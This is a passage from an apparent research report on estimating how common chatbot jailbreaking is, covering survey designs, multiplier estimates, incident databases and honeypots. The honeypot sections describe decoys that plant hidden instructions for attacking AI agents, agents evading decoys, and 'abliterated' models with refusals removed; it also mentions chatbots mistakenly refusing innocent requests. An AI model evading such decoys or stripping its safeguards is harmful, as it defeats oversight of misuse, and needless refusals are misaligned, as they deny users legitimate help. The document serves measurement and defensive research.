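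Researchers should pay people for answering questions, never for jailbreaking. Asking applicants for a working jailbreak as proof of membership would mean paying them to break the rules and collecting dangerous material. Researchers could instead ask about things members would know, such as how the group admits people, though members could share the answers with outsiders. Payment also shouldn't depend on what people say about their own conduct, or some will exaggerate.

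Participants could come to harm if a provider or the police obtained the study's records. Sosenko and Bramley kept phone numbers on a different platform from the survey answers, so that anyone who broke into one wouldn't have the other. Inie and colleagues listed their interviewees' job titles and employers separately from the other details, because together they would have identified the interviewees. In a study of jailbreakers, researchers could avoid asking for account names or prompts, and delete payment details as soon as they had paid participants. They should also tell participants in advance what they would do if someone described a plan to cause serious harm.

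Coded contacts are a particular concern because the people participants describe haven't consented. A code that fits hundreds of phone numbers hides a person from someone who has only the code, but it offers far less protection against someone who already has a list of suspects. If the police had the phone numbers of 200 people, the chance that a given person shared a seven-digit code with anyone else on the list would be less than 2%, so a match would nearly always point to one person.

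Outside events can make a study dangerous to take part in, even if it was fairly safe when it began. *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* reports on a survey of men whose relationships were illegal. Recruitment dropped after the arrest of three activists in June 2008, recovered in August, and dropped again after further arrests in September. Participants received 1,706 coupons, and recruits redeemed 455. Jailbreakers usually face much milder risks, but a wave of bans or a prosecution during the study could have a similar effect. Researchers should be ready to stop the study. An independent team would also find it easier to earn participants' trust than a provider that normally bans them.

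### Asking ordinary people whom they know

The network scale-up method avoids most of these problems because nobody has to admit to anything or recruit anyone. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (Laga, Bao and Niu, 2020) traces it to researchers who were in Mexico soon after the 1985 earthquake and wanted to know how many people had died. One of them asked people around Mexico City how many of the dead they had known. Researchers have since used it to estimate the number of heroin users, sex workers and children who choked on objects.

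The method assumes that the group makes up the same share of respondents' acquaintances as of the whole population, so

size = population × reported members / total acquaintances.

Suppose a survey in a country of 10 million people asks 2,000 adults how many people they know who regularly jailbreak chatbots. Respondents have 100 acquaintances each on average, or 200,000 in total, and they report 100 jailbreakers among those acquaintances. The estimate is 10,000,000 × 100 / 200,000, or 5,000 jailbreakers. If that estimate is right, a survey that asked the same 2,000 people about themselves would find one jailbreaker on average.

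Few people can say how many acquaintances they have, so researchers estimate the number by asking respondents how many people they know in groups of known size, such as doctors or widowers. If those groups together contain 300,000 of the 10 million people, and a respondent knows three of them, the respondent has about 10,000,000 × 3 / 300,000, or 100 acquaintances. In practice, researchers ask about many groups, because an estimate based on three people would be very imprecise.

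The survey must define "know" and "jailbreak". If respondents count online friends in other countries among the people they know, the estimate will include people outside the population. The survey should also ask about people who jailbreak regularly, because a question about anyone who had ever tried it would cover many more people, and their friends would seldom know.

Laga and colleagues give the standard error as the square root of (population × size / total acquaintances). For the invented survey it is 500, which gives a 95% interval of about 4,000 to 6,000. That is quite precise for such a rare activity, but it assumes that respondents know about every jailbreaker among their acquaintances.

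### Secrets, social circles and bad memories

Many respondents won't know that a friend jailbreaks chatbots. Researchers call this transmission error and correct for it by dividing the estimate by the share of a jailbreaker's acquaintances who know about the jailbreaking. If a quarter know, the hypothetical estimate rises from 5,000 to 20,000.

| Share of acquaintances who know | Estimated jailbreakers | 95% interval if the share is exact |
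|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 4,000–6,000 |
| 49% | 10,200 | 8,200–12,200 |
| 25% | 20,000 | 16,100–23,900 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 40,200–59,800 |

In a field study that Laga and colleagues describe, people with HIV said that 49% of their relatives knew about their infection. This figure can't simply be applied to jailbreaking, because HIV carries more stigma and relatives aren't typical acquaintances. Acquaintances may also not know about something a person isn't hiding. In another study, many twins, diabetics and widows had acquaintances they hadn't told. Similarly, a jailbreaker might never mention the hobby to a relative, even with no reason to hide it.

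Barrier effects arise because some people are much more likely than others to know members of the group. Doctors know other doctors, and programmers probably know more jailbreakers than farmers do. Suppose programmers are 5% of the population and know an average of one jailbreaker per two programmers, while everyone else knows an average of one per 38 people. A representative survey would still give the correct average, but if programmers made up 20% of the respondents, the estimate would rise from 5,000 to about 12,100. Laga and colleagues mention a survey that overestimated how common HIV was in the United States because it interviewed only people in Florida.

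Respondents make errors when recalling whom they know, and many surveys give them about 30 seconds to think through everyone. They tend to report too many members of small groups and too few members of large ones, so this error would probably inflate an estimate of jailbreakers. Respondents may also count a friend who used jailbreaks two years ago but has since stopped, which would make the result a poor measure of current prevalence.

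Some people don't report friends they know are members, particularly when an interviewer is in their home. Others report friends who aren't members, perhaps because a friend boasted about a jailbreak that never happened. False reports greatly distort the estimate when true ones are rare. If 1% of the 2,000 respondents wrongly report one jailbreaker each, those 20 reports add 1,000 people to the simple estimate. Dividing that estimate by a quarter raises the error to 4,000.

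### Measuring visibility

Feehan and Salganik (2014), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, found a way to avoid several of these assumptions. Each time a respondent reports a member of the group, some member is the subject of a report, so the two totals must be equal. If respondents report only real members, then

size = total reports if everyone took the survey / average number of people who would report each member.

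Researchers estimate the top number from the survey. In the invented country, 2,000 people made 100 reports, so 10 million people would make about 500,000. The bottom number is a member's average visibility. If a typical jailbreaker has 100 acquaintances, and a quarter of them know about the jailbreaking and would report it, the visibility is 25 and the estimate is 500,000 / 25, or 20,000 jailbreakers.

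This version also allows for jailbreakers who know fewer people than average. If jailbreakers know only 50 people each and a quarter of those would report them, average visibility is 12.5 and the estimate is 40,000. The simple formula doesn't account for this, because it uses the number of people respondents know, not the number jailbreakers know. The method can also count teenage jailbreakers through a survey of adults, as long as visibility is defined as the number of adults who would report each one.

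Feehan and Salganik compared the two versions in simulated populations of 5,000. In one case, the survey could reach only half the population, respondents reported only half of the members they knew, and members were less likely to know non-members than if people had mixed at random. The simple version's estimates averaged about 50, while the generalised version gave the correct answer of 150. False reports would have made the generalised estimate too high, but the simulation contained none.

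To measure visibility, researchers have to interview some members of the hidden group. They could ask a jailbreaker, "How many postal workers do you know?" and then, "How many of them know that you jailbreak chatbots?" Similar questions about other groups of known size give an estimate for the whole population. People in these groups must be about as likely as anyone else to learn that someone they know jailbreaks chatbots. Postal workers would probably be suitable, but programmers would make jailbreakers seem more visible than they are. People tend to overestimate how much others know about them, which would make the final estimate of the number of jailbreakers too low.

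For the interviews, researchers again have to find jailbreakers who will talk to them, which is difficult. Feehan and Salganik note that researchers most often use respondent-driven sampling for this, but the people it reaches may be unusually visible. Suppose half of the 20,000 jailbreakers belong to groups, and 40 people would report each of them, while the other half work alone, and 10 people would report each of them. Average visibility is 25. If the researchers can recruit only from the groups, they will measure it as 40 and estimate 12,500 jailbreakers. That estimate would be 7,500 too low, even though some of the survey reports would concern people who work alone.

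## Asking people about their own jailbreaking

Surveys can reach people who never post jailbreaks, trigger a detector or join a group. If the sample is representative, a survey directly estimates the share of a known population that jailbreaks. But the answers depend on respondents' honesty, understanding and attention, and even a small share of wrong answers can ruin the estimate if jailbreaking is rare.

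### A direct question

The 2024 survey by Grosse and Ebert seems to be the only recent one that asked a broad sample of chatbot users about jailbreaking. They recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request, and then whether the respondent had ever tried to make it "output something it intentionally refused to at first". They avoided the word "jailbreak" because people can do it without knowing the term.

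Of the 351 people who had encountered a refusal, about two-thirds had tried to get past one: 114 had tried once and 117 had tried several times. Their three main motives, given about equally often, were having fun, exploring the chatbot's limits and getting a particular piece of information.

The question overcounts jailbreaking by including people who reword a harmless request after a mistaken refusal. One respondent explained that the chatbot had misinterpreted the input and "I was doing nothing wrong". The question also misses people whose jailbreaks work the first time, because someone who has never seen a refusal doesn't get the follow-up question.

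The result also depends on how often chatbots refuse. If providers stopped their models from refusing innocent requests, fewer people would have refusals to get around, and the same survey would show a fall in jailbreaking. A better survey would ask every respondent about the act itself, such as whether they have used a prompt designed to get a chatbot to break its rules.

### Concealment, misunderstanding and boasting

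Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a question's sensitivity leads respondents to distort their answers only if four conditions hold. Respondents must have someone in mind, such as an interviewer, a spouse or the police, think that person could find out or guess their answer, think that person would prefer a particular answer, and expect a bad consequence for giving a different one.

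Someone who coaxed a chatbot into writing a gory scene probably has little to fear from an anonymous survey, but someone who uses jailbreaks to commit fraud could easily meet all four conditions. Willingness to disclose also depends on the audience, and people will sometimes tell researchers what they hide from those around them. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 users of AI chatbots told researchers that they had hidden their use from somebody.

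Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with 30 years of list experiments, an indirect method explained below, and found that concealment usually changed the result by less than 10 percentage points. An error of that size matters more when the activity is rare. If 5% of people jailbreak and all of them deny it, the result is wrong by only 5 points, but the survey has missed all of them. The share of people who deny illegal behaviour can be large. Blair and colleagues cite a review in which 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their use.

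Misunderstood questions can make a survey's estimate of jailbreaking too high or too low. Grosse and Ebert tested their questionnaire on three volunteers, who all found the jailbreak questions unclear. After the researchers rewrote the questions, four new testers had only minor comments. Even so, respondents may disagree about whether a chatbot's refusal was intentional or just a failure.

Boasting inflates the estimate, because some online circles treat a jailbreak as an achievement. Blair and colleagues make a similar point about racist views, which some groups flaunt and others hide. Asking when the jailbreak happened and which chatbot was involved might expose some invented claims, but it would also discourage people with something to hide.

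### Randomised response

Indirect methods protect respondents because nobody can tell from one person's answer what that person has done. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the oldest, randomised response, in 1965. According to Utrecht University's *Warner’s original method*, each respondent gets two statements and uses dice, cards or coins to decide which one to answer. In a jailbreaking survey, the statements could be "I tried to jailbreak a chatbot in the past month" and "I did not try to jailbreak a chatbot in the past month". The respondent says only "true" or "untrue", and the interviewer doesn't know which statement the answer refers to.

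Let *p* be the chance of getting the first statement, π the share of people who jailbreak, and λ the share who answer "true". Jailbreakers answer "true" if they get the first statement, and everyone else does if they get the second, so

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

Suppose 1,000 people each draw from ten cards, eight of which lead to the first statement, and 260 people answer "true". The estimate is (0.26 + 0.8 − 1) / (1.6 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.6, or 10%.

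The noise that protects respondents also makes the estimate less precise. The 95% margin of error in this example is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The protection is also incomplete, since 31% of people who answer "true" are jailbreakers, compared with 10% of the whole sample. Setting *p* closer to one-half would protect respondents better, but at exactly one-half, the answers would contain no information about jailbreaking.

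Randomized response has many variants, and *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) sets out five designs. In the forced-response design, each person rolls dice or flips a coin, and the result determines whether they answer honestly or give a fixed answer. A person who distrusts the survey may say "no" regardless of the result, which makes the estimate too low.

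### The crosswise model and the list experiment

The crosswise model gives respondents no obviously safe answer to choose. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) describe it in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*. Respondents see a sensitive question alongside a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January or February, and report only whether their two answers are the same or different. Neither reply looks incriminating, and respondents don't need dice, so the method suits online surveys.

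Warner's formula still applies. Now λ is the share who say "the same", and *p* is the share of people whose mothers were born in those two months, which is about one-sixth. If 10% of respondents jailbreak, about 77% should say "the same".

In a list experiment, researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four ordinary activities, and the other sees the same list with jailbreaking added. Everyone reports how many they have done, but not which ones. If the average is 1.9 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, about 10% of respondents have jailbroken a chatbot.

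This works only if the extra item doesn't change how people count the others, and *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* provides ways to detect violations of the method's assumptions. The protection fails for a jailbreaker who has done everything on the list, because a count of five reveals all five. Researchers can make this less likely by choosing activities that people rarely combine.

List experiments are very imprecise because the counts vary for reasons unrelated to jailbreaking. With 2,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the standard error of the difference is √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000), or 0.032, so the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The table compares the designs for a hypothetical survey of 4,000 people in which everyone follows the instructions and answers honestly.

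| Design | Margin if 10% jailbreak | Margin if 1% jailbreak | People needed to measure 1% to within half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±0.9 points | ±0.3 points | 1,500 |
| Crosswise model, *p* = 1/6 | ±2.0 points | ±1.8 points | 50,000 |
| Warner's method, *p* = 0.8 | ±2.3 points | ±2.1 points | 70,000 |
| List experiment | ±6.2 points | ±6.2 points | 615,000 |

Lying can cause a smaller error than this loss of precision. If 1% of people jailbreak and all of them deny it, a direct question gives an estimate of zero, which is off by 1 percentage point. The list experiment is typically off by about 3 points, even if everyone is honest, so it would be more accurate than the direct question only if concealment shifted the direct result by more than about 3 points. Blair and colleagues also conclude that, in general, list experiments are far less accurate than direct questions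 at typical sample sizes. In *Asking Sensitive Questions*, Ulrich, Schroter and Striegel (2012) calculate how well various designs can detect low rates, such as the rate of doping among elite athletes. Researchers could use these results to choose a sample size.

### Tests against a known answer

A 2011 referendum in Mississippi let researchers compare these methods with an actual result. Voters decided whether to amend the state constitution to declare that life begins at conception. In a telephone poll the day before, only 44% of likely voters said they would oppose the amendment, but 57.6% voted against it. Many people had apparently not wanted to tell a pollster how they would vote.

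In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro sampled 2,655 people listed in official records as having voted. They used several methods to ask how these people had voted on the amendment, and compared the estimates with the official results in 19 counties. In most counties, the direct question underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 points. The list experiment was closer, and randomised response was closer still, with an error at best a tenth of the direct question's. More people declined to answer with randomised response than with the other indirect methods, but fewer than with the direct question.

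The results are encouraging for randomised response, but they probably exaggerate how much people lie in general. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose counties where the "no" vote was surprisingly high because voters there seemed especially likely to hide it. A "no" vote was also common, with a median of 63.9% across the sampled counties. An error of a few points matters little when estimating a share that large, but it would exceed the true rate of an activity found in 1% of people.

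Höglinger and Diekmann tested the crosswise model on traits that almost nobody has. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection very rare in Germany. Among the third of the sample who answered directly, none of 548 people reported a transplant and 2 of 547 reported Chagas disease. The crosswise model estimates were 8% and 5%.

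Random answers could produce errors of this size. Respondents who pick "the same" or "different" at random pull the crosswise estimate towards 50%. If nobody has the trait, the estimate is 5% when 10% of respondents answer at random and 8% when 16% do. Höglinger and Diekmann suspected that some respondents had rushed through the instructions and that some of the harmless questions had worked badly, but no single cause explained all of the errors.

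Earlier researchers often missed the problem because they assumed that higher estimates of bad behaviour were more honest. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, warn that indirect techniques can count innocent people as guilty. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, report an average difference of 4.88 points between crosswise and direct estimates across 141 items. That is no larger than the false positive rates for organ transplants and Chagas disease, so much of the apparent gain in honesty could be error.

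Comparing totals with official figures, as in Mississippi, doesn't rule out false admissions. When Höglinger and Diekmann checked individual answers about a school qualification against the same people's earlier answers, they found a false positive rate of 7%. The overall estimate was still about right because false denials happened to cancel out false admissions. The two errors can't be expected to cancel out for jailbreaking, because few people do it and so few can falsely deny it.

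A jailbreaking survey that used the crosswise model should therefore include at least one item that is true of almost nobody, such as having used a chatbot that doesn't exist. If 5% of respondents appear to have used it, a 6% estimate for jailbreaking means very little. Subtracting the 5% from the 6% would only roughly correct the estimate, because the false positive rate can differ between questions, as it did between transplants and Chagas disease.

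### Students who use AI to cheat

No published survey seems to have asked about jailbreaking with an indirect method, but several have asked students about cheating with AI. In an interview with Kapoor for UC Berkeley, the education researcher Igor Chirikov describes a survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024. An indirect method produced an estimate that at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it. About two-thirds of the students used AI, so this is roughly 6% of all respondents. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users.

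Chirikov considers the 9% estimate conservative, partly because students had to recognise that their use broke the rules. A jailbreaking survey that asked about breaking a chatbot's rules would likewise miss people who didn't realise they had broken them. Even a sample of 95,000 would be too small for a list experiment to measure an activity that 1% of people engage in, because with a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points.

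Other surveys give higher figures. Newton, in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used a modified list experiment and estimated that 22% of the students surveyed had cheated in the 2023/24 academic year. Some of the activities they reported weren't clearly cheating, so the definition of cheating may explain part of the difference from Chirikov's 9%. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed Vietnamese undergraduates and found a rate almost three times as high with a list experiment as with a direct question. Students may have hidden their cheating when asked directly, but the higher figure could also include false positives.

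Asking people about others doesn't settle how common a behavior is. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* reports a study in which about 60% of respondents admitted using AI, but the figure rose to almost 90% when they were asked about others. KQED, an American public broadcaster, notes that students may be hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both.

### When careless answers outnumber real ones

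Carelessness is common in online surveys. Of the 1,043 people who completed Grosse and Ebert's questionnaire, 102 failed a quality check, 89 finished in less than half the median time, and 43 said they didn't use chatbots after saying they did to qualify for the survey. Some had more than one problem, and the researchers removed 137 people in all, or 13%. Such checks won't catch a careful respondent who ticks the wrong box once.

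The damage depends on how common the activity is. Suppose every jailbreaker answers honestly, but 1% of everyone else says "yes" by mistake.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of "yes" answers that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25.75% | 97% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 9% |
| 0 | 1.00% | 0 |

In a survey of 10,000 people, a true rate of 0.1% would produce about 110 "yes" answers, and a true rate of zero would produce about 100, all of them false. Chance alone could change either number by about 20, so the survey couldn't show whether there were any jailbreakers. Surveying more people would reduce the chance variation but not the rate of false answers, which researchers would have to know almost exactly to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. Automated detectors have the same problem with rare jailbreaks, but a provider can reread a flagged conversation, while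 a survey team usually can't check an anonymous "yes".

A false "yes" rate of 1% may be too high for a clear question. Two people, 0.4% of those asked directly, reported Chagas disease, and nobody reported a transplant. But even a false "yes" rate of 0.4% is four times a true rate of 0.1%.

### How one answer can dominate a total

Estimating the number of attempts is harder still, because a few people may make most of them. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research criticised surveys of cybercrime losses for this reason. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, scaling the results up to 200 million adults adds $10 billion to the national total. Nobody can report a negative loss, so nothing offsets an exaggerated one. They found that one or two answers often accounted for most of the estimated total.

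A survey of jailbreaking would be just as vulnerable. In an invented country with 10 million chatbot users, 5% are casual jailbreakers who each make two attempts a month, and one in 20,000 is a heavy jailbreaker who makes 5,000. The 500,000 casual jailbreakers make 1 million attempts a month and the 500 heavy ones make 2.5 million, or 3.5 million in total.

A random sample of 1,000 users has about a 95% chance of including no heavy jailbreakers, in which case the estimate will be around 1 million. If it includes one, the estimate rises to about 51 million. The method is correct on average, but a single survey of this size is unlikely to be anywhere near the true number. If a casual user typed 5,000 instead of 5, the result would look the same as finding a real heavy user.

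Removing extreme answers would make the estimate more stable, but it would also remove the people who make most of the attempts. Researchers would do better to report the share of people who jailbreak, which one exaggerated answer can barely change, and estimate the number of attempts from providers' logs.

### What surveys can measure

Surveys are well suited to finding out how many ordinary users have recently tried casual jailbreaking, why they did it, and whether it is becoming more common. Grosse and Ebert found that about a quarter of weekly users had tried to get past a refusal, so a similar survey would hardly be affected if 1% of respondents answered carelessly. Repeating their survey with another 906 users could just about detect a rise from 25% to 30%, provided that the wording stayed the same and chatbots refused about as often.

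An anonymous direct question is probably the best starting point. Researchers could ask about a specific act in the past month, include an item that is true of almost nobody, and use randomised response with a separate random group to check for concealment. If the direct question gave a rate of 20% and randomised response gave 30%, they would have reason to suspect that some people hid the act when asked directly, unless randomised response also gave a high rate for the item that should be near zero.

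A survey of ordinary size cannot count a few hundred serious attackers in a country of millions. The sample would include hardly any of them, they would have the strongest reasons to refuse or lie, and other people's mistaken answers could easily outnumber theirs. The indirect designs reduce the incentive to lie, but they add noise, which makes such a small group even harder to detect, and some also produce more false positives.

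## Working back from traces and known cases

Researchers can learn more from a small survey of jailbreakers by combining it with a known number, such as how many jailbreakers a provider has banned. They can also look for the effects of misuse, such as scam messages and attacks on servers, which may be visible even when the conversations that produced them are not.

### The multiplier method

The multiplier method divides a known count by the share of the group that should be in it:

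size = known count / share of the group who say they are in it.

If a provider banned 300 actors for jailbreaking last year, and 15% of a separate sample of actors say they were among those banned, the estimated total is 300 / 0.15, or 2,000 actors.

Cheng and colleagues point out that this has the same form as the two-list estimate. If the sample contains 200 actors and 30 of them were banned, the two-list formula also gives 300 × 200 / 30, or 2,000. But the provider doesn't have to match anyone's records, because participants report their own bans and can stay anonymous.

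A representative sample would include even people the provider could never catch. Someone who uses only a downloaded model will say "no", which lowers the share and raises the estimate by the right amount. The method therefore depends heavily on the sample being representative and on both sources describing the same thing.

| What must hold | How it could fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
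| Same definition | The provider counts bans for all violations, but the survey asks only about jailbreaking | Too high |
| Same unit | The provider counts accounts, and some actors have several | Too high |
| Same period | The provider counts one year's bans, but the survey asks about bans at any time | Too low |
| Same place | The count comes from one provider, but the survey includes bans by any provider | Too low |
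| Representative sample | Researchers recruit in a forum where banned users gather | Too low |
| Banned actors stay in the group | Some quit after the ban, so they are in the count but not in the sample | Too high |
| Accurate answers | Participants hide a ban or don't know the reason for it | Too high |

Health researchers often use the method. In *Assessing Bias in Population Size Estimates Among Hidden Populations*, Chabata, Fearon and colleagues (2020) estimated the number of sex workers at nine sites in Zimbabwe. Their known count was the number of women who had visited a health programme in the previous six months. To make the count and the survey comparable, they used the programme's identifiers to count each woman once, excluded women under 18, as the survey did, and told survey participants the exact date the six months began. They also avoided using the programme to find the first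 participants, which would have made the share of participants who had visited it too high. A provider would make the same mistake if it recruited survey participants by replying to their ban appeals.

The estimates ranged from 194 women at one site (95% interval 62 to 325) to 805 at another (456 to 1,142). The researchers aimed to interview about 200 women at each site, so a total as low as 62 is hardly plausible. They concluded that most of the estimates might be biased, probably downwards.

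In one check that would suit jailbreaking well, they compared participants who said they had visited the programme with the programme's records of its visitors, and at most sites found no evidence of a difference. A provider could compare the countries and payment plans of participants who report a ban with those of everyone it banned. A large difference would suggest the sample was unrepresentative or some of the reported bans were false.

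The known count can also be incomplete. *Using data from respondent-driven sampling studies to estimate the number of people*, a study of people who inject drugs in Estonia, relied on one hospital for its count of those receiving HIV treatment. Some patients may have received treatment elsewhere, which would make the estimate too low.

An estimate can also start from a membership count instead of a ban. *Exploration of the population size of men who have sex with men* took the number of men registered on the social app Blued and used a questionnaire to find what share of male students who have sex with men used it. For jailbreaking, the count could come from the membership of a Discord server or the customer list of a criminal service, if investigators obtained one.

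Sampling error is substantial. If 30 of 200 randomly chosen actors report a ban, the true share could easily be from 10% to 20%, so the total could be from 1,500 to 3,000. If the researchers instead recruited the sample through personal contacts, and the design effect was 11, as Goel and Salganik found in Colorado Springs, the share could be from about zero to 31%. The total would then be at least about 950, with no useful upper limit.

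### Measuring drug use from sewage

Chemists can estimate how much cocaine a city uses without asking anyone, because the body turns part of each dose into a substance called benzoylecgonine and excretes it. They measure its concentration in sewage and multiply by the daily flow to get the load, which is the total amount that passes through the treatment plant in a day. Then

drug used per person = load × weight adjustment / (share excreted × population).

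The weight adjustment, about 1.05, allows for cocaine molecules being slightly heavier than those of benzoylecgonine.

In an invented city of 200,000 people, sewage contains 1 microgram of benzoylecgonine per litre and flows at 50 million litres a day, so it carries 50 grams of benzoylecgonine a day. If users excrete, as benzoylecgonine, 35% of the cocaine they take, the city uses 50 × 1.05 / 0.35, or 150 grams of cocaine a day, which is 0.75 milligrams per resident.

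The same load would imply 210 grams if the share excreted were 25% and 117 grams if it were 45%. Researchers can at least measure that share by giving volunteers a known dose. They also need to know how many people the sewers serve, including commuters and tourists.

The result is an amount of cocaine rather than a number of users. If a dose is 100 milligrams, 150 grams could be one dose each for 1,500 people or five each for 300. An estimate of jailbreaking based on its effects would likewise measure how much jailbreaking occurs, not how many people do it.

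### Traces of jailbreaking

The closest equivalents to benzoylecgonine are malicious code, scam text and abusive images that show signs of AI origin, along with reports from victims. To turn a count of these into a count of jailbreaks, an analyst would need two shares:

jailbreaks = traces found × share of traces that involved a jailbreak / share of jailbreaks that leave a trace somebody finds.

For simplicity, this assumes that each jailbreak leaves at most one trace. Suppose investigators find 600 scam websites with AI-written text.

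| Share of traces that involved a jailbreak | Share of jailbreaks that leave a trace somebody finds | Estimated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 600 |
| 10% | 2% | 3,000 |
| 30% | 0.5% | 36,000 |

Nobody seems to have measured either share, so any of these rows could be right. Researchers have no equivalent of giving volunteers a known dose, and the shares would probably change whenever models, safeguards or criminals' habits changed. The estimate would also leave out jailbreaks that produce nothing for outsiders to find, such as ones people do for fun or to learn something.

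The share of traces that involved a jailbreak is especially hard to measure because a product made without one could look the same. A fraudster can ask a chatbot for a polite email about an unpaid invoice, which there is no reason to refuse. Malware may consist of ordinary functions that the programmer requested one at a time. An abusive image may come from a model that never had safeguards. The victims who report these products usually don't know how the criminal made them.

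Investigators often can't tell which model was involved, let alone what the user typed. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Say Shibboleth* that a server's defender sees only the requests that reach the server and the commands that run on it, not the attacker's conversation with the model. In one campaign they describe, investigators could identify the model as DeepSeek because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

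### Incident databases

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported cyberattacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have used it. The number rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The paper grades the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, and reports name the model in 119. The list includes frauds with cloned voices and faked video calls, which may not have required a jailbreak.

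The compilers warn that they count published reports, which cover only what people noticed and wrote up. Reports could rise faster than attacks because more companies now look for AI in attacks and incidents involving AI are more newsworthy. Reports could also lag behind attacks if AI became so ordinary that nobody mentioned it.

How often publishers report the same attack is a poor basis for estimating how many attacks go unreported. The database has 201 incidents with one independent publisher and 57 with two or more. With these counts, Chao's formula for repeat sightings gives at least 201² / (2 × 57), or about 354 unreported incidents. Many incidents would have a single publisher even if reporting were complete, because a provider is often the only organisation that can see how an attacker used its model. This would make the estimate too high. Publishers also tend to pick up the same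 dramatic cases, which would make it too low.

### Decoys as sensors

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no real users, so anyone who tries to break into it is probably an attacker or a researcher. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, set up decoy servers at ten internet addresses in several countries. They gave some servers sensitive-sounding names and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

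The researchers wanted to count AI agents that were attacking without human control. They hid instructions in the text that the servers displayed, assuming that a language model might follow them but a simple program would not. They then used response times to separate agents from people, because their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. One visitor followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so was probably human.

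The servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions in about three months. Eight of them, or about one in a million, looked like they might have come from AI agents. The project's post, *Hunting for AI Hackers*, concluded that criminals were only beginning to use such agents for mass hacking. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard showed totals of 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents by December 2025. Three of the 14 also passed the timing test.

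These are counts of attempts, not attackers. The 14 attempts came from seven addresses, three of which accounted for ten. The counts also leave out any agent that ignored the hidden instructions. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, so the decoys may detect a shrinking share of the agents that reach them.

How many attackers such a count represents depends on how they choose their targets. If an attacker tries 1% of all internet addresses at random, the chance of reaching at least one of ten decoys is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Detecting ten such attackers would therefore suggest about 105 in all, or 210 if only half of those who reached a decoy followed its hidden instructions. But an attacker who targets one particular company has almost no chance of reaching a decoy elsewhere. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their servers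 covered only a small part of the internet and one type of service, and could miss sophisticated attackers with better-protected targets.

None of these totals measures the number of jailbreaks, because an attacking agent may run on a model that its user jailbroke, a model with no safeguards, or a model whose safeguards the request didn't trigger.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) used decoys that looked like open servers running Ollama, a popular program for using downloadable models. Over 84 days, the four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated attempts to find servers and list their models, though some visitors tried to extract information or manipulate a model with prompts. One address sent 63,690 requests, about 22% of the total, while the typical address sent two or three. The decoys didn't run a model, so they couldn't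 show whether a jailbreak would have worked.

*AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Amazon's larger network of decoys recorded a rise in attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems, from about 680,000 to 6.2 million in a year. These attacks targeted the software around models, such as the servers that run them. A few programs scanning the internet more often could produce much of the increase.

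Decoys may become more useful for counting if they can identify the attacker's model. Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that release fake credentials only after an agent has stated which model it runs on and written some text, such as a record of a system change. Models write these records differently, which helps to tell them apart. The method picked the correct model from 15 candidates 90% to 92% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false model name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the model. The test doesn't show how well the method works on other models.

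A provider could use such decoys to check its own detector. Suppose decoys record 40 attacks that run on the provider's model, and the provider finds the matching conversations in its logs by time and content. If its detector had flagged ten of them, it caught 25%. If the provider has confirmed 500 such attacks from the detector's flags, the multiplier method gives an estimated total of 500 / 0.25, or 2,000 attacks. Unlike planted attacks, the attacks that decoys record come from real attackers, but they overrepresent people who attack many targets indiscriminately.

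Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking tool that identified 97% of open-source decoys when its instructions included clues to look for, compared with 19% without them. If attackers adopted such instructions widely, decoys would record fewer attacks even if the real number stayed the same.

### Activity that no provider can log

People who run a model on their own computer, where no provider can see what they do, can also alter it. Elzer and colleagues describe "abliterated" models, whose weights have been changed so that they no longer refuse requests but keep most of their abilities.

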